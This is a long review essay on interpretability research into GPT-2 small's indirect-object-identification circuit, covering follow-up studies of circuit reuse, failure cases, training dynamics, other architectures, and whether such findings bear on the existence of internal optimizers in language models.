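Attention measurements support this explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 shift in the same direction.

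Other heads favour John even in the full model. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John", and induction head 6.9 favours him strongly. This may be why the model still usually gets DoubleIO right. The second "John" is both the most recent name and the subject of the final clause, so we can't tell from these prompts which of the two matters.

### The same heads with more inputs

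Nainani and colleagues next looked for circuits that would match the full model on the new prompts. They restored the paths from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, which added 10 connections to the original 110. In the TripleIO circuit, they added another 10 for the third "Mary".

With these additions, the circuit's logit difference was 1.621 on DoubleIO and 0.974 on TripleIO. The gap from the full model shrank from 1.95 to 0.25 on TripleIO, but only from 0.60 to 0.50 on DoubleIO, where the circuit's logit difference went from too high to too low. The enlarged circuit still lacks something that helps the full model choose Mary on these prompts.

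Nainani and colleagues also repeated the 2022 study's path patching on the new prompts. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, as did the same kinds of earlier heads, and no other head had a large enough effect to add. The new circuits therefore contain the same 26 heads, and the original connections make up 92% of the DoubleIO circuit and 85% of the TripleIO circuit. These percentages are high partly because the researchers built the new circuits by adding to the old one, so the lack of important new heads is better evidence of reuse.

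The model thus seems to apply one mechanism to both names. It marks the second "Mary" much as it marks the second "John", and each mark reduces the name movers' attention to the name it refers to. When both names are repeated, the marks compete, and the outcome depends on how much attention each S-inhibition head gives to each one. The model therefore doesn't simply remove every repeated name, although it appears to when only John's name is repeated, because there is no competing mark. It also doesn't follow the rule "avoid the subject of the last clause", because a model that did would not get worse when Mary is mentioned again.

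The order of the names also affects the competition. Both the model and the new circuit did better on DoubleIO when Mary came first in the opening clause. Nainani and colleagues suspect that this is due to previous-token head 2.2, which records far more about whichever name comes first. The other previous-token head, 4.11, shows no such difference between the two names. Their evidence comes mainly from where the heads attend, and they left for later work a fuller study of how the model chooses between two repeated names.

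### Names the model confuses

The three-step rule does not depend on which names are used. The 2022 study sampled its names at random and mostly reported averages, which would hide a pair that regularly fails. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, Mehta (2024) ran GPT-2 small on every sentence that the original names, places, objects and subject-first templates can produce, about 9 million sentences.

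The model preferred the wrong name in 1.348% of the sentences, or roughly 125,000. It failed more often with some pairs of names than with others. When Lisa was the subject and Katie the right answer, the average logit difference was only 0.02, so the model had almost no preference between the two. When Lisa was the subject and the right answer was anyone but Katie, the average was 1.82. The averages were also low, between 0.20 and 0.28, when Lisa was the subject and the right answer was Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay.

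The model may not have a separate rule for Lisa. It could carry out the usual computation and add a constant preference for "Lisa" over "Katie". It would then do unusually well when Katie is the subject and Lisa is the right answer, so comparing each pair in both directions would test this. If the model also did badly with Katie as the subject, a simple preference between the names could not explain the results, and we would have to look at how the heads process that pair.

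### Two measures of accuracy

GPT-2 small gets 99.3% of IOI prompts right by one measure and 79.7% by a stricter one. Wang and colleagues, who reported the higher figure, counted a prompt as correct if the model scored "Mary" above "John", even if it scored another word above both. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let the model continue each sentence and counted a success only if the first word it produced was the right name. It succeeded on 239 of 300 prompts.

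The gap is not surprising, because a model can rank Mary well above John and still continue with a word like "the".

Most of the failures that Moghadasi and Ghaderi found involved one object, "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts (93.3%) in which the subject gave the keys, and on 19 of the 255 (7.5%) with the other seven objects. The effect persisted when they regenerated the prompts with different random seeds, and the failure rate for the keys ranged from 75.0% to 93.3% over five sets.

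They first suspected that the model was confusing door keys with cryptographic keys. A sparse autoencoder feature with the automatic label "cryptographic keys" was on average 56 times more active on the failures than on the successes. But the explanation did poorly in three checks:

- Removing the feature did not help. Accuracy on the prompts about keys went from 6.7% to 4.4%.
- The feature was the strongest correlate of failure in only one of the five sets of prompts.
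- A simple classifier predicted failures as well from the raw residual stream as from the 100 most informative features.

A more ordinary explanation is that "the" often follows "the keys to", as in "the keys to the house". If so, many of these failures don't come from confusing two people. The scoring counts "the" and the wrong name as the same kind of failure, so we can't use it to check this explanation. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses a different rule when the object is a set of keys. The errors that Zhang and colleagues traced to objects such as a bone are better evidence about whether the rule depends on the object, because in those cases the model did prefer the wrong person.

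### Three people, letters and passive sentences

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the task more widely. They measured how often GPT-2 small was right on 500 prompts of each kind:

| Change to the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None, with the subject's name first | 99.6% |
| None, with the right answer first | 98.8% |
| "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names | 99.8% |
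| John "was given" the drink, and the model must say by whom | 94.8% |
| An extra sentence about Mary | 68.4% |
| Three people, two of whom give something to the third | 60.8% |

The last row shows most clearly that the model doesn't always follow the three-step rule. If Mary, John and Sam go to the store and "John and Mary gave a drink to", dropping the repeated names leaves only Sam, which is the right answer. But the model gets nearly 40% of these prompts wrong.

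A mechanism adapted to pairs of names would have this weakness. Kissane and colleagues found that the signal the model relies on most indicates whether the repeated name came before or after "and". That is enough to identify the answer when there are two people, but not when there are three and two of them are repeated. Nobody has tested whether this is why GPT-2 small fails here, but the result is better evidence for a narrow heuristic than for a general procedure for discarding names.

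### Do different prompts use different circuits?

The model could succeed on two kinds of prompt by handling them differently. The 2022 team said that the model probably uses subtly different circuits for different templates, and two studies from 2026 compared circuits directly.

Franco and colleagues, whose single-prompt circuits in GPT-2 small split into two groups by name order, saw no clear division between the 15 templates within either group, so changes such as "While" for "Then" seem to matter much less than which name comes first. (In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the wording mattered more.)

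The two groups feed name mover 9.9 in different ways. When the right answer is the second name, four heads mark it with a signal that another language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at END, and the match makes 9.9 attend to the name. When the right answer comes first, this can't work, and 9.9 relies on signals with vaguer labels about parallel structure. The labels are only suggestive, but Franco and colleagues also compared the signals numerically, without using the labels, and found that those reaching 9.9 in the two cases pointed in partly opposite directions.

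Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt works on another. For each kind, they built a circuit from the 5% of connections that mattered most. Their main method estimates the importance of all connections together, but for GPT-2 small they also used a slower one that ablates each connection in turn. The table gives the slower method's results. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a fully ablated model.

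| Prompts A and B | A's circuit on B | B's own circuit on B | B's circuit on A | A's own circuit on A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary; extra sentence about Mary | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary; three people | 0.77 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Right answer first; subject first | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Names; letters | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the circuits for ordinary prompts and for prompts that repeat Mary's name are interchangeable. This suggests a single procedure and supports Nainani and colleagues' finding that the model reuses the same heads. The main method's results support this only in part, because the circuit it found on the longer prompts did worse on ordinary ones. But the circuits it found in GPT-2 small were also less faithful to begin with.

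In the next two rows, the subject-first circuit handles both orders, but the circuit for the opposite order does badly on subject-first prompts. The subject-first circuit may include most of the other one, or the two may be different mechanisms that partly overlap.

The comparison between names and letters is the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because neither circuit works well on the other's prompts. The main method gave the same result in GPT-2 small and in two larger models. In GPT-2 small, the two circuits shared 30% of their combined connections, compared with 3% expected by chance and 58% for circuits from two halves of the same set of prompts. However, the letter prompts also end differently. Their last word is "Person", which has already occurred three times, so the model might find the answer partly by copying what followed "Person" before. That would be a different mechanism,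 but we would learn little from it about how the model tells two named people apart.

A high faithfulness score on a mixed set of prompts can't rule out separate mechanisms either. Rai and colleagues mixed IOI prompts with prompts from an unrelated task, continuing a repeated list of names, and searched for a single circuit. In GPT-2 small, that circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. The circuit found on IOI alone scored 0.24 on the lists, and the one found on the lists alone scored −0.47 on IOI. All but 2% of the mixed circuit's connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. Wang and colleagues' prompts mix both name orders, so their circuit could also combine two mechanisms without losing faithfulness.

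Whether GPT-2 small has one procedure or several therefore depends partly on the level of description. The model uses the same heads on most of these prompts, but the signals that direct them depend on the order of the names. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar split in five newer models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included IOI. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of heads and MLPs that mattered most and checked how many of these also mattered on at least half of the other prompts for that task. Typically about 89% did. When they applied the same test to individual MLP neurons, the figure was about 4%.

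The view that the model relies on a patchwork of heuristics fits the signals and neurons better than it fits the attention heads. A general mechanism for directing attention away from a marked name seems to serve many kinds of prompt, while narrower cues, such as which name came first, help determine which name it suppresses. The model's errors also seem to come from fixed cues. For example, a remark about Mary that has no bearing on who receives the drink makes the model much more likely to choose John.

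## Other tasks and other models: are the parts specific to this task?

Researchers have compared the IOI circuit with circuits for other tasks, in larger models, at earlier stages of training, and in a model without attention heads. Many of its parts are general, and similar steps appear in other models, although different heads carry them out. The heuristic-patchwork reading instead predicts that a model uses different narrow rules for different tasks, so the heads that complete sentences about Mary and John should do little on other tasks, and another model might well have learned other rules.

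### The same heads on a different task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI with a task called Colored Objects. A typical prompt starts with a solved example, which shows that the answer should be a colour. It then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. The task doesn't involve indirect objects, but both tasks require the model to pick one word from a few candidates in the text, using a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") as the clue.

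GPT-2 small does badly on Colored Objects, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 384 heads. They first repeated the 2022 analysis of IOI and found the same kinds of heads. However, the negative name mover in GPT-2 medium, head 19.1, attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of the wrong name, whereas those in GPT-2 small lower the score of "Mary". Head 19.1 contributed more to the logit difference than any other head.

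On Colored Objects, the model worked in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before.
2. "Content gatherer" heads bring information about the pencil from the question to the end of the prompt.
3. Mover heads attend to the colour words and copy the one they attend to most.

The repeated word therefore directs the mover heads' attention to the right place, rather than away from the wrong one as in IOI. Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching and found 25 heads that belonged to both circuits. Four belonged only to the IOI circuit (three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover) and three only to the Colored Objects circuit (the content gatherers). The circuits therefore share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads.

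That figure is not typical of pairs of tasks in general, because Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects after noticing that its solution resembled the IOI circuit. They also examined two tasks that seemed less similar to IOI. In one, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year is later than the first, and in the other it names a country's capital.

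| Circuits compared | Shared parts | Overlap |
|---|---:|---:|
| IOI and Colored Objects | 25 of the 32 in either circuit | 78% |
| Capitals, with both IOI and Colored Objects | 4 of the 16 in the capitals circuit | 25% |
| Later year, with Colored Objects | 4 of the 18 in the later-year circuit | 22% |
| Later year, with IOI | 3 of the 18 in the later-year circuit | 17% |

(Counted in the same way as the lower rows, Colored Objects shares 25 of its 28 heads with IOI.)

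The low figures come mainly from the MLPs, which do most of the year comparison and most of the recall of facts about countries. Where these tasks need an operation like those the IOI heads perform, the model often uses the same heads. Four of the seven heads that produce the capital are also mover heads in the other two tasks. They attend to "France" and use information that early MLPs have added at that position to raise the score of "Paris", which isn't in the prompt.

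### Repairing one task with parts from another

GPT-2 medium always answered Colored Objects with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The S-inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of singling out the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced the three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours:

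| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| S-inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The experimenters had to know which colours were wrong to set the attention, so they were effectively giving the model the answer. The gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model could have solved the task unaided. The effect on the mover heads is more informative, because the experimenters did not directly change those heads' attention. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The S-inhibition heads therefore influence the mover heads on colours much as they do on names.

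Changing that link's target redirects what comes after it, which is one property that alignment researchers looked for in a general search process. But the S-inhibition heads only mark words to avoid, and neither they nor the mover heads compute which answer would best meet some objective. When the marks were unhelpful, as they normally were on this task, the model was wrong half the time.

Merullo and colleagues suspect that the S-inhibition heads come too early in the model to use the output of the content gatherers. The content gatherers are mainly in layers 11 and 12, and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. If that is right, the S-inhibition heads could help GPT-2 medium with the task but don't receive the necessary information in time.

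### What makes a part general

A duplicate-token head's comparison does not require the token to be a name, and a mover head copies whatever it attends to. The rule "output the name that was not repeated" comes from how these heads connect on IOI sentences, not from any single head.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes name movers as specific to tasks like IOI, unlike induction heads, but notes that nobody had characterised their behaviour on text in general. The results from Colored Objects and capitals suggest that this description is too narrow, at least for GPT-2 medium.

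Shared heads are still weaker evidence than they might seem, because a head can carry different information in two tasks. Li and Subramani compared six task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, a newer model from Meta, and found 17 components common to all six. Fourteen were whole MLP layers and only three were attention heads. Any task might need those MLPs for basic processing, so we learn little about how the model solves any one task from finding them in every circuit. Merullo and colleagues' forced-attention experiment is more convincing than their 78% figure because it tested what the shared heads do.

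Heads can also look more specialised than they are. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) re-examined heads involved in contextual entrainment, the tendency of language models to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. Separate searches for different relations, such as a country and its capital, had found different sets of heads. But these sets repeatedly included a component that also worked for other relations, which comparing lists of heads would not have shown. The type of relation mainly adjusted the component's effect.

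### Larger models and longer training

IOI and Colored Objects seem to share fewer heads in larger models. Merullo and colleagues ran a preliminary version of their comparison on GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, looking only at the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, at least four of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads on Colored Objects, though they weren't among the top ten for that task. A larger model has more heads that can perform the same operation, so two tasks can both rely on that operation but use different heads.

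Tigges and colleagues traced circuits throughout training in Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI with copies saved along the way. The models they studied ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and they followed each over 300 billion tokens of text. The smallest model never learned IOI. In the others, name movers appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before the model became good at the task or at about the same time.

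Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over and the model's performance held up. To check whether the method had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues measured three links in the circuit:

- from name movers and copy-suppression heads to the answer
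- from S-inhibition heads to name movers
- from duplicate-token and induction heads to S-inhibition heads

For each link, they calculated the share of the total effect that came from heads of the expected type. This share was above 70% for the link to the answer and generally above 50% for the others. It stayed fairly steady through training, even when individual heads changed roles. This is good evidence that the main steps persist, but with a share of 50%, half the effect could come from heads that nobody has classified.

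The circuit also differed between models. Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, so it presumably relied on induction heads to detect the repeated name. In both Pythia and GPT-2 medium, copy suppression helped by making the wrong name less likely. The two heads that work against the right answer in GPT-2 small therefore seem peculiar to that model, and they are weak evidence that circuits in general contain opposing parts.

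Larger Pythia models also tended to have larger IOI circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the number of components. The task was no harder for them, and all the models with at least 160 million parameters ended up about equally good at it. The extra heads mostly duplicated the roles of other heads. A circuit can therefore gain many overlapping parts without gaining new rules, so the number of heads is a poor measure of how much of a patchwork a model is.

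All the Pythia models learned from the same data, which may explain why they arrived at similar circuits at similar times. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks could allow a greater variety of solutions. Their results support extending the account of IOI to larger models, but not to tasks that small models can't do.

### A model without attention heads

Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, instead of looking back at earlier tokens through attention. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a version with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. Each prompt names three people, two of whom then give something to the third, usually in a second sentence. They used three names because they found results from two-name prompts misleading. The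 model got about 96% of these prompts right.

Much of the relevant information passed through layer 39. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso blocked every layer from moving prompt-specific information between tokens, then unblocked layers one at a time until the model could do the task again. They always needed to unblock layer 39 first. This layer shifts information about each name forward by one token and supplies the last position with the information the model needs.

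They also changed the answer by editing the names at layer 39. For each name, they averaged the layer's input over many prompts. They then subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for another name. This changed the model's preference as intended more than 95% of the time. An average taken from the first name in the list also worked for the second or third, so layer 39 may not depend on a name's place in the list, or a later step may correct for the wrong place. GPT-2 small relies heavily on whether the repeated name came before or after "and", so the two models may identify the repeated name differently.

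Averages from the opening list worked much less well for the names in the second sentence. Those names are repeats, and some layer before 39 must have represented them differently. This would fit a mechanism that detects repeated names and then excludes them, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not trace how the earlier layers detect the repeats or how the later ones decode the answer. Mamba shares some of GPT-2 small's redundancy. In either model, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could remove about half of the layers with little loss of accuracy by repeatedly removing the layer whose loss did the least harm.

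### Models trained only on this task

Training a model only on indirect object identification can show how much of the circuit the task itself requires. Adhikari (2025) did this in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reducing each sentence to three names between two markers. The models had to give the answer after the second marker. For example, "John Mary John" should give "Mary", and "John Mary Mary" should give "John". The models had no MLPs and an internal width of 8 numbers, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small.

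A model with one layer and one head learned to output one of the two names in the prompt but could not tell which was right. With two heads, and the same number of parameters, it got every sequence right. One head mostly adds the scores of both names. The other mostly raises the right name and lowers the wrong one. If $r$ and $w$ are the directions that promote the right and wrong names, the two outputs are roughly

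$$(r + w) + (r - w) = 2r$$

The wrong name cancels out, leaving the right one. The heads' roles are not completely separate, since the second head's output also has a component that promotes both names.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head per layer. In this model, the first head changes where the second attends, much as S-inhibition heads influence where name movers attend in GPT-2 small. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second head's query reduced accuracy by about 100%. Training on the same small task can therefore produce either two heads that add their outputs or one head that directs another's attention.

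These models are far simpler than GPT-2 small in other ways too. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, built from only six names, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model learned a rule that would work on new names. The model also never had to recognise that a sentence called for a name. Still, the result fits the small-task reading, because two heads are enough for the basic choice between names and the model needs nothing resembling search. Adhikari suggests that circuits in ordinary language models are more complex because the same parts have to serve many tasks. That would also explain why so many heads in the IOI circuit are useful in other tasks.

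### Why three heads can be enough

In November 2026, Diaoxuan He, Linqian Wu and colleagues reported a much smaller number for GPT-2 small itself. *Same behavior, different mechanism* uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name, so that one calls for "Mary" and the other for "John". The experimenters run the model on one prompt but replace the outputs of a set of heads $S$, at the last token only, with their outputs on the other prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then prefers the other prompt's answer. If $\mu_S$ is the share of swaps that succeed, the circuit size at a threshold $\tau$ is the size of the smallest set that exceeds it:

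$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}$$

He and colleagues tested every combination of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and in every possible pair. They repeated these tests on five models with GPT-2 small's architecture. Another team had trained the five models the same way except for the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training.

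| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

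The finding of three heads is compatible with the 2022 count of 26 because the two studies had different aims. Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that account for the behaviour when everything else is ablated, whereas He and colleagues looked for the fewest heads that can switch the answer while the rest of the model keeps running.

The three heads in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads, which carry information about the repeated name to the end of the prompt. Replacing their outputs makes the name movers attend to the other name, which they then copy as usual. The name movers are still necessary, but the experiment doesn't count them because it didn't need to replace their outputs. It also can't count the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, because the circuit uses them earlier in the prompt and the swaps affect only the last token.

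The exact number also depends on the threshold. GPT-2 small's best three heads barely pass 90%. Reaching 95% takes four heads in GPT-2 small but three in two of the five seed models. In one seed model, the number needed for 95% rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training, although the model's accuracy on the task hardly changed.

Comparing GPT-2 small with the other five models doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, since the training recipe also differed. Among the five, only the seed changed, and the heads that switch the answer still vary. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so the difference between 8.4 in one model and 8.7 in another is meaningless, but the layers are comparable. Every pair has one head in layer 8, while the other is in layer 9 in one model and layer 10 in the rest. This looks like variation on a common design, although the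 experiment doesn't identify what each head does. Heads may also form at fairly consistent times across seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads appeared at roughly the same stage of training in different seeds of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model.

Small sets of heads can also switch the answer in newer and larger models. He et al. repeated the test on seven models trained to follow instructions, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. At the 90% threshold, the smallest sufficient set for IOI had at most seven heads in every model, including one with 1,280 heads. As in GPT-2 small, this shows how few heads can redirect the answer, but many more may help produce it.

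### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Arithmetic is the clearest example of a capability built from many narrow rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, completes prompts such as "226 – 68 =" in one step. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position. MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer, and about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers are enough for any one operator.

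Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Many neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they can put it ahead of the other numbers, even though no single pattern identifies it as the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules contribute independently and in no particular order.

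They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. That figure depends partly on the categories they chose and on how much overlap with the expected pattern they counted as a match. They therefore also tested the rules by removing all the neurons of one type, which reduced accuracy more on sums that fit the pattern than on sums that didn't. Accuracy on the sums that fit started at 95% and fell by an average of 29%. It didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer.

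The model's errors also fit this account. On average, sums it got wrong had more matching neurons than sums it got right, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer. For example, a neuron for even numbers might fail to respond to 226. A person using the standard method for subtraction can slip at a particular step, whereas this model can fail because its imprecise rules together contribute too little to the correct answer.

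Nikankin and colleagues found that removing the relevant neurons from Pythia-6.9B badly damaged arithmetic at every checkpoint they tested, starting with the first that was good at it. The neurons in the final mechanism appeared gradually, with no sign that a more general method came before them or later replaced them. The bag of heuristics was therefore not left over from an early stage of training either.

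The IOI circuit is a much weaker example of a bag of heuristics than arithmetic is. Its backup heads can replace the name movers because they do a similar job on the same sentences, whereas the arithmetic neurons cover different sets of sums. The IOI heads depend on one another in sequence, so changing the S-inhibition heads changes what the name movers copy. Heads from the IOI circuit also help with tasks about colours and capitals, while about 45% of the important arithmetic neurons for each operator matter only for that operator.

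The contrast may come partly from which components researchers studied. In the arithmetic circuit, the attention heads move information in a fairly general way, and the narrow rules are in the MLPs. Most studies of IOI have examined the heads and left the MLPs running. Li and Subramani found that individual neurons vary far more between prompts than heads do, so a neuron-by-neuron study of IOI might uncover narrow rules there too.

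## From many small mechanisms to no internal optimizer: the argument and the replies

Wang and colleagues make no claim about internal optimizers in their 2022 paper. They wanted to find out whether researchers could explain a natural behaviour of a real language model, and their conclusions are about interpretability. Nobody else seems to have published an argument that starts from the IOI circuit and concludes that language models have no internal optimizers. The version here is a reconstruction, which combines claims that several writers made separately:

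1. GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences through many narrow, overlapping mechanisms, and none of them searches for options that score well on an objective.
2. The model's other capabilities work in the same way, and so do those of other language models.
3. A model whose capabilities all work this way has no internal optimizer.

If all three premises are true, language models have no internal optimizers.

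The closest published argument is *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a post from October 2024. It proposes treating everything a neural network computes as a bag of heuristics, and it cites the backup name movers in support, since a network that learned several similar heuristics at once would have redundant parts. But it also says that a model might search or plan, with heuristics carrying out the steps. The post therefore accepts something like premise 2 but rejects premise 3.

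Premise 1 is well supported for the attention heads. Experiments on these heads found no process that compares candidate answers with an objective, although most of those experiments left the MLPs running. The other two premises are more doubtful.

### From one task to the whole model

The 2022 team suspected that other capabilities were at least as fragmented as IOI, and guessed that most language-model behaviour consists of "massive amounts of correlations/heuristics" spread across the network. They did not test this guess, which came from the part of the circuit they understood least. They had struggled to explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", because many parts of the model each seemed to contribute a little.

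Arithmetic is better evidence because there is a short, general method for a model to learn. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama3-8B uses a bag of heuristics instead. One objection is that a model would still learn a general algorithm with enough training. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* accepts that this is probably true, but predicts that models will become transformative well before then.

A commenter on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* compared gradient descent with evolution to suggest why training might produce many small mechanisms. Gradient descent changes a model's weights in whatever direction most reduces the error on the current examples. Evolution makes random changes and keeps the ones that do well over whole lifetimes, so it can keep a change that is mediocre in any one situation but valuable across many. A very general learning algorithm might be such a change,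 and gradient descent would tend to miss it and learn local patterns instead.

The commenter admitted that this theory was unpolished, and the IOI heads are a problem for it. Merullo and colleagues found that many of the same heads also contribute to a task about colours, so gradient descent evidently finds some general mechanisms. A general search process would be far more complex than a head that copies words, but we can't assume that each capability has its own small set of rules.

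### Looking under the streetlight

The 2022 team called their work "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. They chose IOI largely because it was crisp and algorithmic, reasoning that a task with discrete steps is more likely to be carried out by discrete parts of the model and handled entirely by a single circuit. They also warned that IOI was probably unrepresentative of the behaviours people want to understand.

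Choosing tasks this way could bias premise 2 in either direction. By the team's reasoning, the behaviours they passed over are less orderly than IOI. If a task chosen for its neatness involves backup heads, heads that lower the right answer's score, and a signal that depends on the word "and", then ordinary behaviours may be messier still. On the other hand, *The Heuristics Hypothesis* points out that researchers can recover simple heuristics more easily than complex data structures, so they would report mostly heuristics even if a model contained plenty of both.

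The more serious problem, which underlies the small-task reading, is that IOI doesn't require search, so finding none there is poor evidence about other tasks.

Wang and colleagues defended narrow case studies by comparing them with model organisms in biology, which lead to discoveries that hold for other species. The comparison is a good defence of studying the mechanisms they found. Researchers first noticed backup behaviour in the IOI circuit, for instance, and later found similar compensation in other models. The comparison is a much weaker basis for conclusions about which mechanisms are missing. Biologists learned a great deal about heredity from fruit flies, but they could not infer from the flies' lack of lungs that mammals have none.

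Even a high score on a wide range of text could leave out the mechanisms that matter most here. A later review of the 2022 work illustrated this with invented figures. Suppose random guessing has a loss of 10 nats (a unit of prediction error, so lower is better), the full model has a loss of 2.1, and the part that researchers can explain has a loss of 2.6. The explanation then recovers

$$\frac{10 - 2.6}{10 - 2.1} \approx 93.7\%$$

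of the model's improvement over guessing. But a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might also reach 2.6. The missing 6.3% could then include everything that the larger model can do and the smaller one can't. If internal optimizers appear only in very capable models, they could be in that remainder.

### Search in a fixed number of layers

Another argument for premise 2 is that the design of a transformer makes search unlikely on any task. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from the winter 2022 cohort of a training programme for alignment researchers, makes this case against "clean" search, meaning a procedure that repeats the same simple step or that someone could easily write as a computer program. Its main example is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore possible sequences of moves.

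The post gives several reasons to expect heuristics instead:

- With a fixed number of layers and no shared weights, a 12-layer model could manage only about 12 steps of tree search, and the repeated copies of the procedure would waste space. Heuristics would probably work better.
- Networks can pack many functions into the same set of numbers, an effect called superposition. This favours compressed shortcuts, even if they fail in unusual cases.
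- Most tasks don't need open-ended search, and complicated heuristics can often approximate a limited one.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero normally combines a neural network with tree search, but according to the post, the network still plays very well without this external search, with a rating of 3055. The post doesn't present this as evidence of an internal optimizer. The network might simulate moves internally, or its heuristics might approximate what a search would find, and we can't tell which from its playing strength.

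One commenter thought superposition supported the opposite conclusion. If a layer can do many things at once, it has room for its own copy of a search step, especially if that step reduces errors on many tasks. The reply was that the model could probably make better use of the space, but this was very uncertain.

There is also evidence beyond small linear models that transformers can run a learning procedure internally. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained 12-layer transformers to work out an unknown function from examples in the prompt. The transformers did about as well as a small neural network trained on the same examples with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Averaging the nearest examples could not explain this performance. For linear models, researchers estimated the weights from a transformer's residual stream. The estimates seemed to improve in later layers, as they would if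 the transformer were refining a solution step by step.

A possible explanation is that attention is already close to a single step of gradient descent, so a layer doesn't need to learn the whole procedure from scratch. Training would also reinforce one useful step even if no other layer had learned it. These findings led one writer to withdraw an argument that internal optimization would be prohibitively difficult for neural networks to implement.

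*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* says the result would be important if true, since it would be an accidental mesa-optimizer, but describes the two papers it discusses as disappointing. The 2022 experiment also used transformers trained specifically to learn functions from examples, so we can't infer from it that ordinary language models do the same. A fixed number of layers limits internal optimization, but these experiments give some reason to doubt that this limit makes it impossible.

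The limit on layers also applies only to the computation behind a single token. A language model reads what it has already written, so it can search for longer in text by listing ten options, scoring each and choosing the best. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* acknowledges this and expresses more concern about models that can plan on a scratchpad or in other external memory. The IOI circuit has little bearing on that kind of planning, because it produces one name in one pass through the model.

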